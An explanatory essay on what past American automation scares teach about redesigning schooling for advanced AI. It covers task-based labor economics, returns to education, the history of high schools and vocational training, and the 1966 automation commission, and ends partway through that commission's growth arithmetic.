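# What past automation scares teach about redesigning education for advanced AI

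## How machines change what schooling is worth

An automation scare is a period of widespread fear that new machines will cause lasting mass unemployment. The United States went through one in the 1950s and 1960s, and AI systems that write, program and analyze have set off another. Reformers tend to respond by proposing changes to schools. They reason that a child who starts school today will look for work around 2040 and should not spend the years until then learning to do what a machine will do for less. The question in 2026 is whether schools should change what they teach now because AI may soon do much of the work they prepare people for.

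For most of the past century, technology pushed Americans towards more schooling. As machines took over farm, factory and clerical work, employers wanted more people with diplomas and degrees, and each generation stayed in school longer than the last. *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (Chalkbeat, 2026), by the education journalist Matt Barnum, raises the worry that AI could reverse this pattern by replacing white-collar workers in large numbers, but notes that nobody yet knows whether it will. The labor economics needed to judge that worry is based mostly on American data.

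### Jobs and tasks

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as drafting a letter, and machines usually take over some of those tasks before others. A machine substitutes for a skill when it does the task the skill was used for, which lowers the pay for that skill. It complements a skill when it makes people who have that skill more productive. A spreadsheet can do both to the same person, substituting for skill at adding columns and complementing skill at working out what the totals mean.

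Automation's effect on pay depends a good deal on which tasks remain. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, such as pricing and compiling inventories, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. After inflation, the typical accounting clerk's hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while the typical inventory clerk's fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Over the same period, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and the number of inventory clerks grew from 0.54 million to 1.48 million.

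Autor and Thompson explain this by expertise, which raises pay and limits who can do a job. Automating a job's easy tasks leaves work that fewer people qualify for, while automating its hard tasks leaves work that almost anybody can apply for. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations, though they concede that the accounting clerks' case might instead reflect firms needing no more bookkeeping than they already had. Thompson's example, in an MIT Sloan article, is taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value once GPS arrived. Pay fell and many more people became drivers. A school that had taught future accounting clerks only to post ledgers would have prepared them for the part of the job that vanished.

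### Drafting and checking

If a report takes six hours to draft and two to check, someone who can do both finishes one in an eight-hour day. If AI could produce the draft instantly and at almost no cost, anyone who can check would finish four reports a day, and someone who can only draft would no longer be able to sell that skill.

The checker earns more only if demand for reports grows enough. Suppose ten people each sold one report a day for $400, and with AI they can produce forty a day between them. If clients want ten reports a day at any price, two or three checkers can do all the work, and the rest will cut their prices to get some of it. If clients will buy forty a day at $150, each checker takes in $600. At $100 a report each is back at $400, and below that they are all worse off despite producing four times as much. So long as all ten stay in work, they gain only if clients spend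 more on reports in total than before. The economist Alex Imas makes the same point in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* with a calculator factory where ten workers become ten times as productive. Customers want no more calculators than before, so the firm dismisses nine of the workers.

The checker might also use the freed hours to check better instead of checking more. Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this the focus mechanism, and his example is a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and gives more care to strategy. In the model he built with fellow economist Avi Goldfarb, a job's output is the product of the quality of each task, so one botched task spoils the whole. Suppose a worker splits the day between two tasks and does each to quality 4, for an output of 16. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the whole day on the other and reach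 quality 8. Output is then 8 times the quality of the machine's work, so it exceeds 16 if that quality is above 2, half of what the worker achieved. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's value even when the machine is worse than the worker at the task it takes over.

All of this assumes that AI only writes the draft. If it also checks a report for $20, and clients trust the result as much as they trust a person's, nobody will pay a person more than $20 for the same check. A worker who does four checks a day would then earn $80, compared with $400 before AI arrived, and the gain from cheap drafts would be gone. Imas argues that firms might be keen to automate this last task because doing so removes the whole wage, whereas automating one task out of twenty still leaves a person on the payroll. A reader of his essay concluded that white-collar workers would become more and more valuable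 and then suddenly lose that value.

It is unclear how much checking people will still do. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, distinguishes producing a first draft from judging it, and assumes that people will keep some of the judging because somebody has to certify the result and answer for it. If so, checkers will struggle to keep up as drafts become easier to produce. Suppose machines can check a fifth of the drafts and people have time to check half of the rest, so that 60 percent are checked. If the number of drafts doubles but people have no more time, the share falls to 40 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats expert checkers as the scarce resource, and calls the use of AI to check AI a "destabilizing illusion".

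These arguments come from models, and so far there is little data behind them. Gan scored 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and found that white-collar occupations that involve a lot of first-version work have grown more slowly. But they did so in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022, which looks more like a long trend than an effect of AI. Gan also suspects that people learn to check work by drafting it, which would make the years between school and work the weak point, but nobody has tested this yet.

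### What schools can teach

Economists call the knowledge and skill that a person can use to produce and earn human capital. General skills, such as reading, writing and mathematics, are useful in many jobs, while specific skills belong to one occupation, tool or employer. The line between them is blurry in practice. In its review of this research, *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) cites a study of heart surgeons whose performance depended partly on the hospital where they operated, and another which found that skill carries over from one job to the next in proportion to how similar the tasks are. A course in one tool may get a graduate hired sooner, but it loses its value when the tool falls out of use, so a school that offers one has to guess how long the tool will last.

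The distinction between codified and tacit knowledge matters more for AI. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from texts or procedures. Tacit knowledge is judgment that comes through practice and is hard to put into words, such as a caseworker's sense of which client needs another call or a surgeon's feel for when tissue is under the wrong tension. Schools mostly teach codified knowledge, since a teacher can explain it to thirty people and then test them on it.

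Ordinary software could do only what a programmer had spelled out step by step, so it replaced routine, codified work first, and tacit skill looked safe. The Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, points out that machine learning does not have this limit, because it infers what to do from examples and can handle tasks nobody wrote instructions for. Economists therefore disagree about what kind of knowledge AI supplies. Levy Yeyati and his colleagues assume that it supplies codified knowledge, which makes a year of school worth less and can make practice early in a career worth more. They note that Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar assume nearly the opposite, that AI supplies the contextual knowledge people used to pick up on the job. People who recommend teaching "judgment" because machines lack it are taking a side in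 this disagreement, usually without saying so.

### Measuring the return

The return to schooling is the percentage rise in pay associated with one more year of education. Schooling may not cause all of that rise, because people who stay in school longer often differ in other ways that raise their pay. To better isolate the effect of schooling, economists look for cases where something other than the student's choice changed the years of school, such as a law that raised the leaving age. *Causal returns to education* (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2026) pools 191 estimates from such cases across 54 countries and puts the return at about 10 percent a year.

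That figure is disputed. Clark and Nielsen (2026), in *The returns to education*, surveyed 79 estimates, which averaged 8.2 percent, and found signs that studies with zero or negative results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they put the return at between 0 and 3 percent. A reply from the Center for Global Development, also titled *The Returns to Education*, applied the standard set of corrections to the same data, and every one gave about 5 or 6 percent. The reply is more convincing because several methods agree, though even its figure is well below the usual one.

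Researchers often report pay differences in log points, which are 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of two wages. One log point is about one percent for small differences, but the two measures diverge for large ones. American college graduates earned about 39 percent more than high-school graduates in 1980 and 79 percent more in 2000, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium?* Those gaps equal 33 and 58 log points. Economists accept the awkward unit because successive changes can be added together. A 50 percent raise followed by a 50 percent cut leaves a worker 25 percent below the starting wage, whereas a rise and a fall of 50 log points cancel.

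Many studies that try to isolate the effect of a school reform or a machine use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In a hypothetical case, one state makes every high school teach programming and a neighboring state does not. Young workers in the first state earn $18 an hour before the reform and $21 five years later, while pay in the neighboring state rises from $17 to $19. About $2 of the $3 rise would probably have happened without the course, so the estimated effect of the course is $1 an hour.

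The method works only if pay would have risen equally in both places without the reform. If the programming state also had a booming software industry, the extra dollar may have nothing to do with school. Careful researchers check whether pay in the two groups moved together in earlier years, which helps but doesn't prove they would have kept doing so. Levy Yeyati and his colleagues used the method to compare the return to schooling in occupations with high and low AI exposure (an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up). They found that since late 2022 the return has fallen by about half a log point in the more exposed occupations relative to the others.

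### The race between education and technology

*The Race between Education and Technology* (Goldin and Katz 2007) gives the standard explanation for why the return to schooling changes. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, and schools keep raising the supply. The pay premium for schooling rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster. In the paper's equation, the logarithm of the pay ratio between college and high-school workers equals a demand term minus 0.61 times the logarithm of the ratio of their numbers. If the number of college workers relative to high-school workers rises by 10 percent and nothing else changes, their relative pay falls by about 6 percent.

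Changes in the supply of educated workers help explain how their pay advantage has risen and fallen in the United States. The spread of high schools after 1910 reduced the extra pay of their graduates. The college premium, the extra pay of college graduates, also fell, then rose until it was about the same in 2005 as in 1915. The relative supply of college workers grew by 3.77 percent a year between 1960 and 1980, but by only 2 percent a year from 1980 to 2005, while the premium rose by 0.9 percent a year. If supply had kept growing at its earlier pace, the premium would have fallen slightly, because each extra point of supply growth lowers the premium's annual growth by about 0.61 points, and the additional 1.77 points would have lowered it by about 1.1. Goldin and Katz conclude that slow growth in education did more than fast technological change to widen the gap.

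Goldin and Katz's equation needs a special adjustment to fit the record in 1949, when wartime wage policies and strong unions had squeezed the college premium, and another for a slowdown in demand after 1992. *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*, a critique in *Econ Journal Watch*, argues that the underlying model failed on later data and that economists rescued it with trend breaks that had little theory behind them. Goldin and Katz can reply that the estimated effect of supply is much the same in most versions. Katz now thinks the framework needs changes for this century. By his figures, rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. The race model is a good guide to what happens when many more people get a diploma that employers want. It is much less helpful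 if machines start to lower the demand for educated workers. The US college premium has shrunk since 2022, on the figures in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026).

### More people, other content, new tools

The race also measures education only in years of school, so a year of Latin counts the same as a year of bookkeeping. Parman (2013), in *Education*, an overview of American economic history, warns that years are an imperfect measure of what people can do, and cites a comparison of countries in which test scores explained three times as much of the variation in economic growth as years of schooling did.

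Schools can respond to a scare by teaching more people or keeping them longer, as the United States did with high schools and then colleges. They can also change what they teach, as when American kindergartens replaced some play with academic lessons and high schools added courses to prepare students for college. Or they can adopt new tools. Radio, television, "teaching machines" and the computer each arrived with great promises, but Barnum concludes in Chalkbeat that all of them failed to transform schooling for the better. Reformers often confuse these responses and use evidence for one to argue for another. High pay for college graduates in the 1990s was a reason to send more people to college, but it didn't show that giving every student a laptop would help them learn or that a word processing class would raise their pay.

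Schools also have purposes besides raising pay. They prepare children to vote and follow a public argument, to live among people unlike their own families, and to find out what they care about. If schooling raised pay by less, the case for a typing class would weaken far more than the case for history, because typing classes have little purpose outside work. School timetables are already full, so an hour for a new subject comes out of an old one. If the old one was history, wage data will not show the loss.

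## High schools and trade courses in the machine age, from 1850

Americans met the spread of industrial machinery with two kinds of schooling. Towns built general high schools, which taught subjects such as English, mathematics and science to teenagers who would go into many different jobs. From 1917 the federal government helped pay for courses that prepared students for specific trades. Much of Europe relied more heavily on trade courses, and several European countries later changed the balance between general and trade schooling suddenly enough for economists to measure the effects.

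High schools spread before the automation scare of the 1930s, and not in response to any earlier one. Railroads and factories were creating office work that required writing and arithmetic, and towns seem to have built high schools because they saw a future for educated people. By the time the scare came, about 70 percent of white Americans outside the cities lived within easy reach of a high school.

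### What the high schools taught

High schools spread quickly across the United States. Doxey, Karger and Nencka compiled a list of the country's high schools and their opening years for *High Schools and the Uneven Rise in American Opportunity* (2026). They found that the share of young Americans living in a town with a high school rose from 17 percent in 1850 to 46 percent in 1910. About 730 towns and cities had a high school in 1850, and nearly 9,700 did in 1900.

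Local taxpayers paid for public high schools, often unwillingly. Many accepted that a town should pay for elementary schooling, but high schools seemed to benefit families who could already afford to do without a teenager's wages. Opponents sued, but a series of rulings in the 1860s and 1870s confirmed that local authorities could tax people for secondary schools, and construction then sped up.

There was less agreement about what to teach. Many schools ran a classical course for pupils going to college and a practical course, with applied mathematics and science, for those going into industry. According to The Harvard Crimson, the lack of uniformity in school programs and college admission requirements led the National Educational Association to set up a committee of ten men in July 1892, chaired by Charles Eliot, the president of Harvard.

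The Committee of Ten organized nine conferences of teachers, each on a subject or group of subjects, and asked them whether schools should teach a subject differently to pupils bound for college, a scientific school or neither. Every conference said no. The committee agreed, and recommended that schools teach each subject "in the same way and to the same extent to every pupil". Pupils could still choose different subjects and drop them at different points. But a future farmer who took algebra would learn the same algebra as a future lawyer, and the school would not have to guess a 14-year-old's future occupation.

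The high school that grew out of the Committee of Ten's report, with four years of study and regular English and mathematics for everyone, was broader than the classical course it replaced. The report is usually criticized for serving the colleges. Knox College's *Committee of Ten's Recommendations, 1892* describes it as putting the high school curriculum under college control, and as resting on a discredited theory that subjects such as Latin exercise the mind as weights exercise a muscle. The criticism is partly fair, since few pupils of the time went to college, but the conferences on history, geography and the sciences were trying to raise their subjects to the standing that Latin, Greek and mathematics already had.

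### What the high schools did for their students

Towns that built high schools were larger and better off than other towns, so their children would probably have done better anyway. To account for this, Doxey and colleagues used difference-in-differences. They compared children living in a town with a high school to children born in the same year, usually in the same county, who lived more than three miles from one.

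Suppose a town opened its first high school in 1885 and a village five miles away never opened one. A girl born in the town in 1875 could enroll at 14, but a girl born there in 1860 was already 25, too old to attend. If the town's girls born around 1860 had no growing lead over the village's girls, but those born around 1875 had a clear lead, the school is the most likely reason. The researchers made this comparison for thousands of places, leaving out the biggest cities. They used census and genealogical records to find the same children as adults, including women who changed their names when they married.

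Attendance at ages 17 and 18 rose by about 3 percentage points soon after a high school opened and by about 10 points after two decades, a 28 percent increase on the 1870 rate. Attendance at ages 11 to 14 barely changed, which suggests that the high school caused the increase rather than a general improvement in local schooling. The 28 percent figure probably understates the change because census takers counted almost any schooling in the past year as attendance. They recorded about 30 percent of 17- and 18-year-olds as attending in 1870, when fewer than 5 percent were finishing high school.

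Women's working lives changed most. Women who had grown up in a high school town were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force at ages 20 to 28. Two decades after a high school opened, they were about 4 points more likely to be clerks, a job that only 0.1 percent of women their age had held in 1860. Nearly all men already worked, but more of them became clerks or professionals, and some went to college instead of starting work. Both men and women became more likely to move at least 50 miles from home.

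The women had lost much of their gain by their thirties. Many employers refused to hire married women or dismissed women when they married, especially in teaching and clerical work, where the new graduates had gone. As a result, many women lost the jobs their schooling had prepared them for.

Doxey and colleagues credit high schools with about a third of the rise in women's labor force participation, from 20 percent of women in their twenties in 1870 to 37 percent in 1930. A safer estimate is between a sixth and a third, because the higher figure depends on an assumption. The share of people living near a high school rose by 55 points over about the same period. Multiplying that by the estimated 4.9-point effect of a nearby high school on women's participation gives 2.7 points, or 16 percent of the 17-point rise. The researchers reach 30 percent by using an effect of 9.4 points instead, which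 assumes that the effect on work kept growing in step with the effect on attendance. This is reasonable, because schools added teachers and courses as they aged.

Poorer children gained much less. Having a high school nearby raised attendance by 7 or 8 percentage points among boys whose fathers had better-paid occupations, and by about 3 points among the rest. The school charged no fees, but a family that sent a 16-year-old there gave up the wages he could have earned, and poorer children were also less likely to be prepared to keep up.

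On average, Black children gained nothing in attendance or in their later jobs. Most of them lived in the South, which segregated its schools, and few communities there built high schools they could attend. The few Black high schools may have helped their students, but there were too few to detect this in the data. Doxey and colleagues also cite Tyson (2025), who found that many of the high schools open to Black students after 1900 concentrated on agricultural and mechanical training in place of a general education, and that the lack of academic courses held back Black economic progress.

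Doxey and colleagues also report Claudia Goldin's estimate that the spread of high schools cut their graduates' pay advantage by 37 log points between the 1890s and 1939. For example, if graduates had started out earning twice as much as people without a diploma, they would have ended up earning about 38 percent more. The earliest graduates therefore gained the most, and they came disproportionately from families that were already comfortable.

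Evidence from people who lived near new high schools suggests that the schools taught useful skills and did not just sort people. The diploma premium might also have fallen if diplomas had only helped their holders compete for a fixed number of good jobs, but then people who lived near a new high school and did not attend should have lost out. Doxey and colleagues checked people who lived three to five miles away, close enough to compete for the same jobs but too far for most to attend. These people's outcomes in their twenties barely changed, and the women did slightly better by their thirties.

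### The Smith-Hughes Act

Manufacturers complained that general high schools taught too little that was useful in a factory, and reformers worried about the many children who left school at 14 for jobs with no prospects. Both groups pointed to Germany, which trained its young workers in a trade. Their campaign produced the Smith-Hughes Act of 1917, which gave the states federal money for teaching agriculture, home economics, and trades and industry. The states or local communities had to match the money. Full-time trade students who did not yet have a job had to spend at least half their school time on practical work. The grants were to reach about $7 million a year by 1926.

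The law broke with the principle of the Committee of Ten by paying schools to teach pupils differently according to the work they were expected to do. The philosopher John Dewey had objected a year earlier that separate academic and vocational schooling would build a class distinction into the high school (Bertrand, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2019, *Improving Educational Pathways to Social Mobility*). The education researcher Jeannie Oakes similarly charged in 1985 that vocational courses had served to keep poor and minority students out of the academic curriculum.

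The effect of Smith-Hughes on its students' pay is hard to determine. Every state joined almost at once, leaving no state outside the program for comparison, and students who chose trade courses differed from those who did not. The good evidence on trade courses comes from later reforms.

### The scare of the 1930s

The Great Depression turned scattered worries about machines into an automation scare. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", though he expected it to be temporary. Two years later an American group called the Technocrats drew wide newspaper coverage by claiming that machines were making human labor and the price system obsolete. About a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933. As late as January 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the country had not yet found work for the people its efficient industries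 no longer needed.

Schools mostly responded by keeping teenagers longer, partly because of policy. Industrial codes in 1933 and a federal labor law in 1938 restricted child labor, and the National Youth Administration, set up in 1935, paid students for part-time work so that they could afford to stay in school. Congress also increased funding for vocational courses in 1936. But many teenagers stayed because they could not find work. The high school graduation rate rose from about 9 percent in 1910 to more than 50 percent by 1940.

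People who blamed machines for the unemployment of the 1930s were largely wrong. War production brought unemployment below 2 percent by 1944, though factories had more and better machines than in 1933, so most of the jobs had disappeared because people and firms had cut their spending. Keeping teenagers in school made sense whichever explanation was right, because there was little work for them. A trade course helped only if employers in that trade were hiring, and in 1933 very few were.

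### How trade courses have fared against general ones

Graduates of general schools usually earn more than graduates of trade schools, but this is weak evidence about the schools, because in many countries the stronger students get the general places. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015), in *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle*, looked at how the gap changes with age. If general schools have always taken somewhat stronger students, the resulting advantage should be about the same for men of 25 and 60. A gap that changes with age would then reflect how well the benefits of each kind of education last.

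The study used surveys from the mid-1990s in 11 countries with large vocational systems, among them Germany, Denmark, Switzerland, Poland and the Netherlands. It covered only men, because women's employment had changed so much between generations. At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap shrank by 2.1 points a decade and closed at about age 49, after which the generally educated men were more likely to be working. The pattern was strongest in Germany, Denmark and Switzerland, where apprentices split their time between a school and a firm. It was absent in four countries with little vocational schooling, including the United States.

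One alternative explanation is that tradesmen's bodies wear out. Hanushek and colleagues tested this with a 2006 survey of more than 100,000 German men by excluding every occupation in which most workers often stand. The pattern remained, and men with a general education became more likely to have a job than men with vocational training at an earlier age, 43. By 65, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

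Tradesmen might also choose to retire early. To check, the researchers studied Austrian plant closures, which force people out of work whether or not they want to retire. They matched 3,417 men who lost their jobs with similar men who did not. Among those under 50, manual workers recovered better than office workers, but among those over 50 they did worse. The test is weaker than it looks because Austrian records do not include a man's schooling. The researchers used manual work as a stand-in for vocational education, but most Austrian office workers had vocational schooling too.

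The early advantage of vocational education can still be worth more than the later loss. Hanushek and colleagues compared earnings over a working life, discounting later earnings by 3 percent a year. Earnings were 24 percent higher with general education in Germany and 6 percent higher in Denmark, but in Switzerland they were 8 percent higher with vocational education. They suggest that vocational education did better in Switzerland because the economy had grown about half as fast as the other two, so trade skills went out of date more slowly. This explanation fits the rest of their argument, but with only three countries it is a guess.

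A weakness of this approach is that it assumes a boy learning a trade in 1995 would age in the same way as a man who was 60 that year and had learned his around 1950. Controlling for literacy scores moved the crossing point from age 49 to 54, which suggests that some of the pattern came from differences between generations of students. A reform that suddenly changes what one group of students learns gives a cleaner test.

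Until 1973, pupils in Romania could enter a trade school after eighth grade and spend 70 to 80 percent of their time there on practical training. That year the government began requiring all pupils to take two more years of general schooling first. In *General Education versus Vocational Training*, Malamud and Pop-Eleches compared men born just before January 1, 1959, whom the change did not affect, with men born just after. Both groups spent about the same number of years in school, but the younger men got more general education and less trade training.

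Communism fell when these men were about 30, and much of Romanian industry then collapsed, so general education should have helped them if it makes people adaptable. The younger men were less likely to be manual workers or craftsmen in 1992, but they were no more likely to have a job and earned no more. In simple comparisons, men who had attended general schools did much better than trade school graduates, but Malamud and Pop-Eleches conclude that this was mainly because general schools had taken better students.

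The Romanian result is weaker evidence against Hanushek and colleagues than it seems. Men born in 1959 were 33 at the first Romanian census in the study and 43 at the last, and in the 11-country data people with general and vocational education have similar chances of a job at around that age. Romania also converted its schools quickly, often keeping the same buildings and head teachers, so some of the new general education may have been poor. Malamud and Pop-Eleches think that overcrowding is unlikely to explain their result.

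Other countries that required more general schooling for trade students also saw little benefit, according to studies summarized by Bertrand and colleagues. The Netherlands added a year of general education to some vocational courses in 1975, and the students earned no more. Croatia made all pupils take two years of general schooling in the mid-1970s, and fewer young men finished high school or university. A Swedish pilot in 1991 added academic content to vocational courses and made their graduates eligible for university. College attendance and pay did not rise, and students with low grades became more likely to drop out and to be unemployed later.

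### Norway's better trade courses

In 1994 Norway tried to improve vocational education instead of cutting it back. Before then, 16-year-olds on the vocational track chose among more than a hundred specialized courses, rarely got apprenticeships, and had to start high school again if they later wanted to go to college. The government reduced the first-year choices to ten broad fields and added a common core of language, mathematics and science. It subsidized apprentices' wages so that more students could spend two years in school and then two in a firm. It also let vocational graduates qualify for college by taking six more months of general courses.

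The reform covered everyone born on or after January 1, 1978. Bertrand and colleagues compared people born shortly before and after that date. Children born in January differ a little from those born in December every year because they are the oldest in their class, so the researchers measured that difference in other years and subtracted it.

Enrollment on the vocational track at 16 rose by 8 percentage points. Among men from disadvantaged backgrounds, defined as the third with the lowest predicted school grades, more finished with a vocational diploma and fewer with an academic one. They were just as likely as before to go to college, and they earned about 5 percent more as adults. They also faced fewer criminal charges as teenagers, probably because more of them were in school.

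Men earning vocational diplomas instead of academic ones can explain only about a fifth of that rise in earnings, given the usual pay for each diploma. Bertrand and colleagues infer that most of the rest came from better vocational courses, but they cannot tell which improvement mattered. The apprenticeships are the most likely explanation, because the Swedish pilot also added academic content and a route to university but did not raise pay.

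Disadvantaged women responded differently. The share who left without a high school diploma fell by about 6 percentage points, from roughly 30 percent, and many took the extra courses that qualified them for college, but their earnings hardly changed. The women mostly trained for health, care and service jobs, while the men trained for better-paid trades such as electrical work. The reform closed about a fifth of the earnings gap between disadvantaged and other Norwegians, but it widened the gap between men and women by about 8 percent.

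### One more shop class

American high schools now rarely put students on a fully separate vocational track, so the practical question is what one more vocational course is worth. Kreisman and Stange (2017), in *Vocational and Career Tech Education in American High Schools*, matched the high school transcripts of about 3,700 people who were teenagers in the late 1990s with their later pay. About 95 percent had taken at least one vocational course. On average they had taken the equivalent of 3.3 year-long daily classes, less than one of them at an advanced level.

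Each year of advanced vocational courses, meaning those past the first course in a field, was associated with nearly 2 percent higher pay, mostly in technical fields and among people without a college degree. Introductory courses, such as beginners' woodwork, typing and cooking, were associated with no gain. The difference may partly reflect who takes which courses. Students with poor ninth-grade marks tended to take more introductory courses but were no more likely to take advanced ones.

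Kreisman and Stange also looked at students who took extra vocational courses only because of their school's graduation requirements. Those students earned no more, which the researchers argue is to be expected if teenagers have a fair idea of what they are good at. Another year of auto shop helps a student who likes engines and does well in the class, but not one who is there only to meet a requirement. If they are right, the 2 percent gain supports letting interested students take more trade courses without requiring everyone to take one.

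### Why the results differ

The same reasoning explains much of why results differ between countries. Romania, the Netherlands, Croatia and Sweden made vocational students take general schooling that most of them had not chosen, and it did not raise their pay. Norway made the vocational track more attractive and left the choice to students, and the men who took it up gained. Studies that compare people who picked different courses mix the value of the course with the strengths of the people who wanted it.

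"Vocational" also covers courses of very different quality, including a term of keyboarding in an American high school and a four-year Norwegian program that ends with two years in a firm. One of the best American results comes from Career Academies, small programs that combine academic and vocational classes with work at local employers. A randomized trial that began in 1993 found that they raised earnings, especially men's, even though students did not get more years of schooling. Like the Norwegian reform, they added contact with employers without cutting academic subjects.

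For anyone worried about machines, the age at which people are studied may matter most. Bertrand and colleagues could follow people only into their thirties, and the people Kreisman and Stange studied were no older. Evidence from Germany and its neighbors suggests that trade courses look best at those ages. The argument against trade courses is that the skills go out of date, which takes decades to show. In 1966 a federal commission took that risk seriously enough to advise putting off vocational training until after high school. The risk applies equally to the trades and apprenticeships that politicians are promoting in 2026.

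Hanushek and colleagues also found that in the apprenticeship countries, most clearly Germany, men with a general education became more likely than tradesmen to take job-related courses as they got older. They may have stayed in work longer because their schooling made them adaptable, or because it made later training easier or cheaper to get, and the data don't show which. If the second explanation is right, a country could keep its apprenticeships and spend more on retraining electricians at 45. Norway may soon provide a test, since the oldest people covered by its reform turned 48 in 2026 and are reaching the age at which having a trade stopped being an advantage elsewhere.

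## The automation scare of the 1950s and 1960s

When the Korean War ended in 1953, about 3 percent of American workers were unemployed. The rate then crept upward for most of a decade and was higher at the peak of each boom than at the peak before. Factories and offices were buying their first computers in the same years, and many Americans concluded that the machines were taking jobs. The resulting automation scare lasted until about 1965.

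Earlier machines had mostly replaced muscle, and somebody still had to watch and adjust them. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described machines that could check and correct their own work using sensors such as thermostats and photoelectric cells. Steel mills and canneries already had some of these machines. Wiener warned that they would cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s, according to a history of the debate in The American Interest. Computers were still rare, with only about 16,000 in the country by the mid-1960s.

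People who feared automation could point to real job losses. According to figures in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), by the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, and the number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many Black families left southern farms for the cities just as factories there were cutting the semiskilled jobs they might have taken.

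A recession in 1960 pushed unemployment to 7.1 percent by May 1961. The blog Conversable Economist quotes a Time article from that February, "The Automation Jobless", in which labor experts worried that new industries would hire too few unskilled people to make up for the jobs lost in old ones. In *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, the economist Ben Seligman cited a government forecast that technology would reduce employment in 18 major industries, including cars and steel.

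### Too much leisure or too little work

Some forecasters expected machines to soon produce plenty with little labor, but they disagreed about how people would live. The sociologist David Riesman worried that Americans would not know what to do with their free time and proposed a federal Office of Recreation. Time's writers expected that by 2000 all Americans would be, in effect, "independently wealthy". The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 that lower-middle-class Americans in 2000 would work two-thirds as many hours as in 1965, and that most people would spend the time on sports, bridge, music, languages or philosophy.

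The pessimists expected the same machines to leave people without wages. The economist Herbert Simon said in 1956 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1964 a group of 35 activists, academics and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson a letter, *The Triple Revolution*, that combined the two predictions. They argued that machines were already pushing people out of work and would soon produce enough for everyone, so the government should guarantee everyone an income, whether or not they had a job.

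If there was going to be less work, schools would have to prepare children for something else. Howard Bowen, the economist who chaired the 1966 commission, wrote in his introduction to its report that education might eventually have to change to help people use "increasing leisure". In 1918, a national committee had already listed the worthy use of leisure among the aims of American high schools.

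The commission's own figures gave little reason to hurry. The average American worked 2,662 hours in 1909 and 1,999 in 1964, and the commission put the usual rate of decline at 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Even at 0.4 percent, hours would take about a century to fall by a third, a drop Kahn and Wiener expected in 35 years. In 2000 the five-day week was still standard. If a school had cut back on preparing its pupils for work in 1965, they would have entered a labor market where people were still expected to work full time for 40 years.

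### What Congress paid for

Congress passed three large education and training laws during the scare, and only two of them responded to it. The exception, the National Defense Education Act of 1958, was a reaction to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite the year before. It funded graduate fellowships, lent money to college students, and helped schools buy equipment for science, mathematics and foreign languages. John Diebold, the consultant who did most to popularize the word "automation", warned against relying on technical subjects. He thought that people needed some technical knowledge but that learning to think mattered more than specialized training.

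The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 was a response to automation. In 1961, President John Kennedy asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete. The government paid for the courses and gave trainees a living allowance. As unemployment fell, experienced workers found jobs without help, and in 1966 officials shifted most of the training places to people who had little schooling or had never held a steady job.

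Congress followed with the Vocational Education Act of 1963. It let states spend federal money on training for almost any job that did not require a college degree, rather than only the few fields covered by the Smith-Hughes Act. It also helped states build vocational schools that served a whole area. Enrollment in federally supported courses nearly doubled between 1964 and 1970, although some of that growth came from office courses that schools had already been teaching without federal money.

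Reformers also hoped to use the new machines to teach. The simplest teaching machines showed a pupil a question, checked the answer and moved on to the next step. By 1966 researchers were trying this with computers, and the commission called the early results "exciting", especially for pupils whom schools had dismissed as slow or unmotivated. It expected machines to take over routine chores and give teachers more time with individual children. That August a congressional subcommittee also published a report on automation and technology in education. But computers cost too much for ordinary schools, and few had one for pupils to use before the late 1970s.

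### The commission's diagnosis

Congress also wanted to know whether the fear was justified. A U.S. Senate committee heard 26 witnesses on related proposals before taking up the bill that created the commission, and Johnson signed the bill in August 1964. The 14 members included the MIT economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, and Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization. Walter Reuther of the auto workers and two other union leaders also served, and the business members included the heads of Polaroid and IBM. Thomas Watson of IBM took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers, because his company sold them.

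The commission reported in February 1966 that machines had not caused the high unemployment. It blamed weak demand, meaning that people, firms and government had not been spending enough to buy what a growing and more productive workforce could make.

The commission expected productivity to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by about 1.9 percent. It concluded that the American economy would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising. Suppose a workforce of 100 people, all employed, makes 1,000 cars a year. If output per worker rises by 2.8 percent, 97 people can make the same 1,000 cars. If the workforce also grows by 1.9 percent, 102 people want jobs, and the factory can employ them all only if it sells about 1,047 cars. Shorter hours would reduce that number a little.

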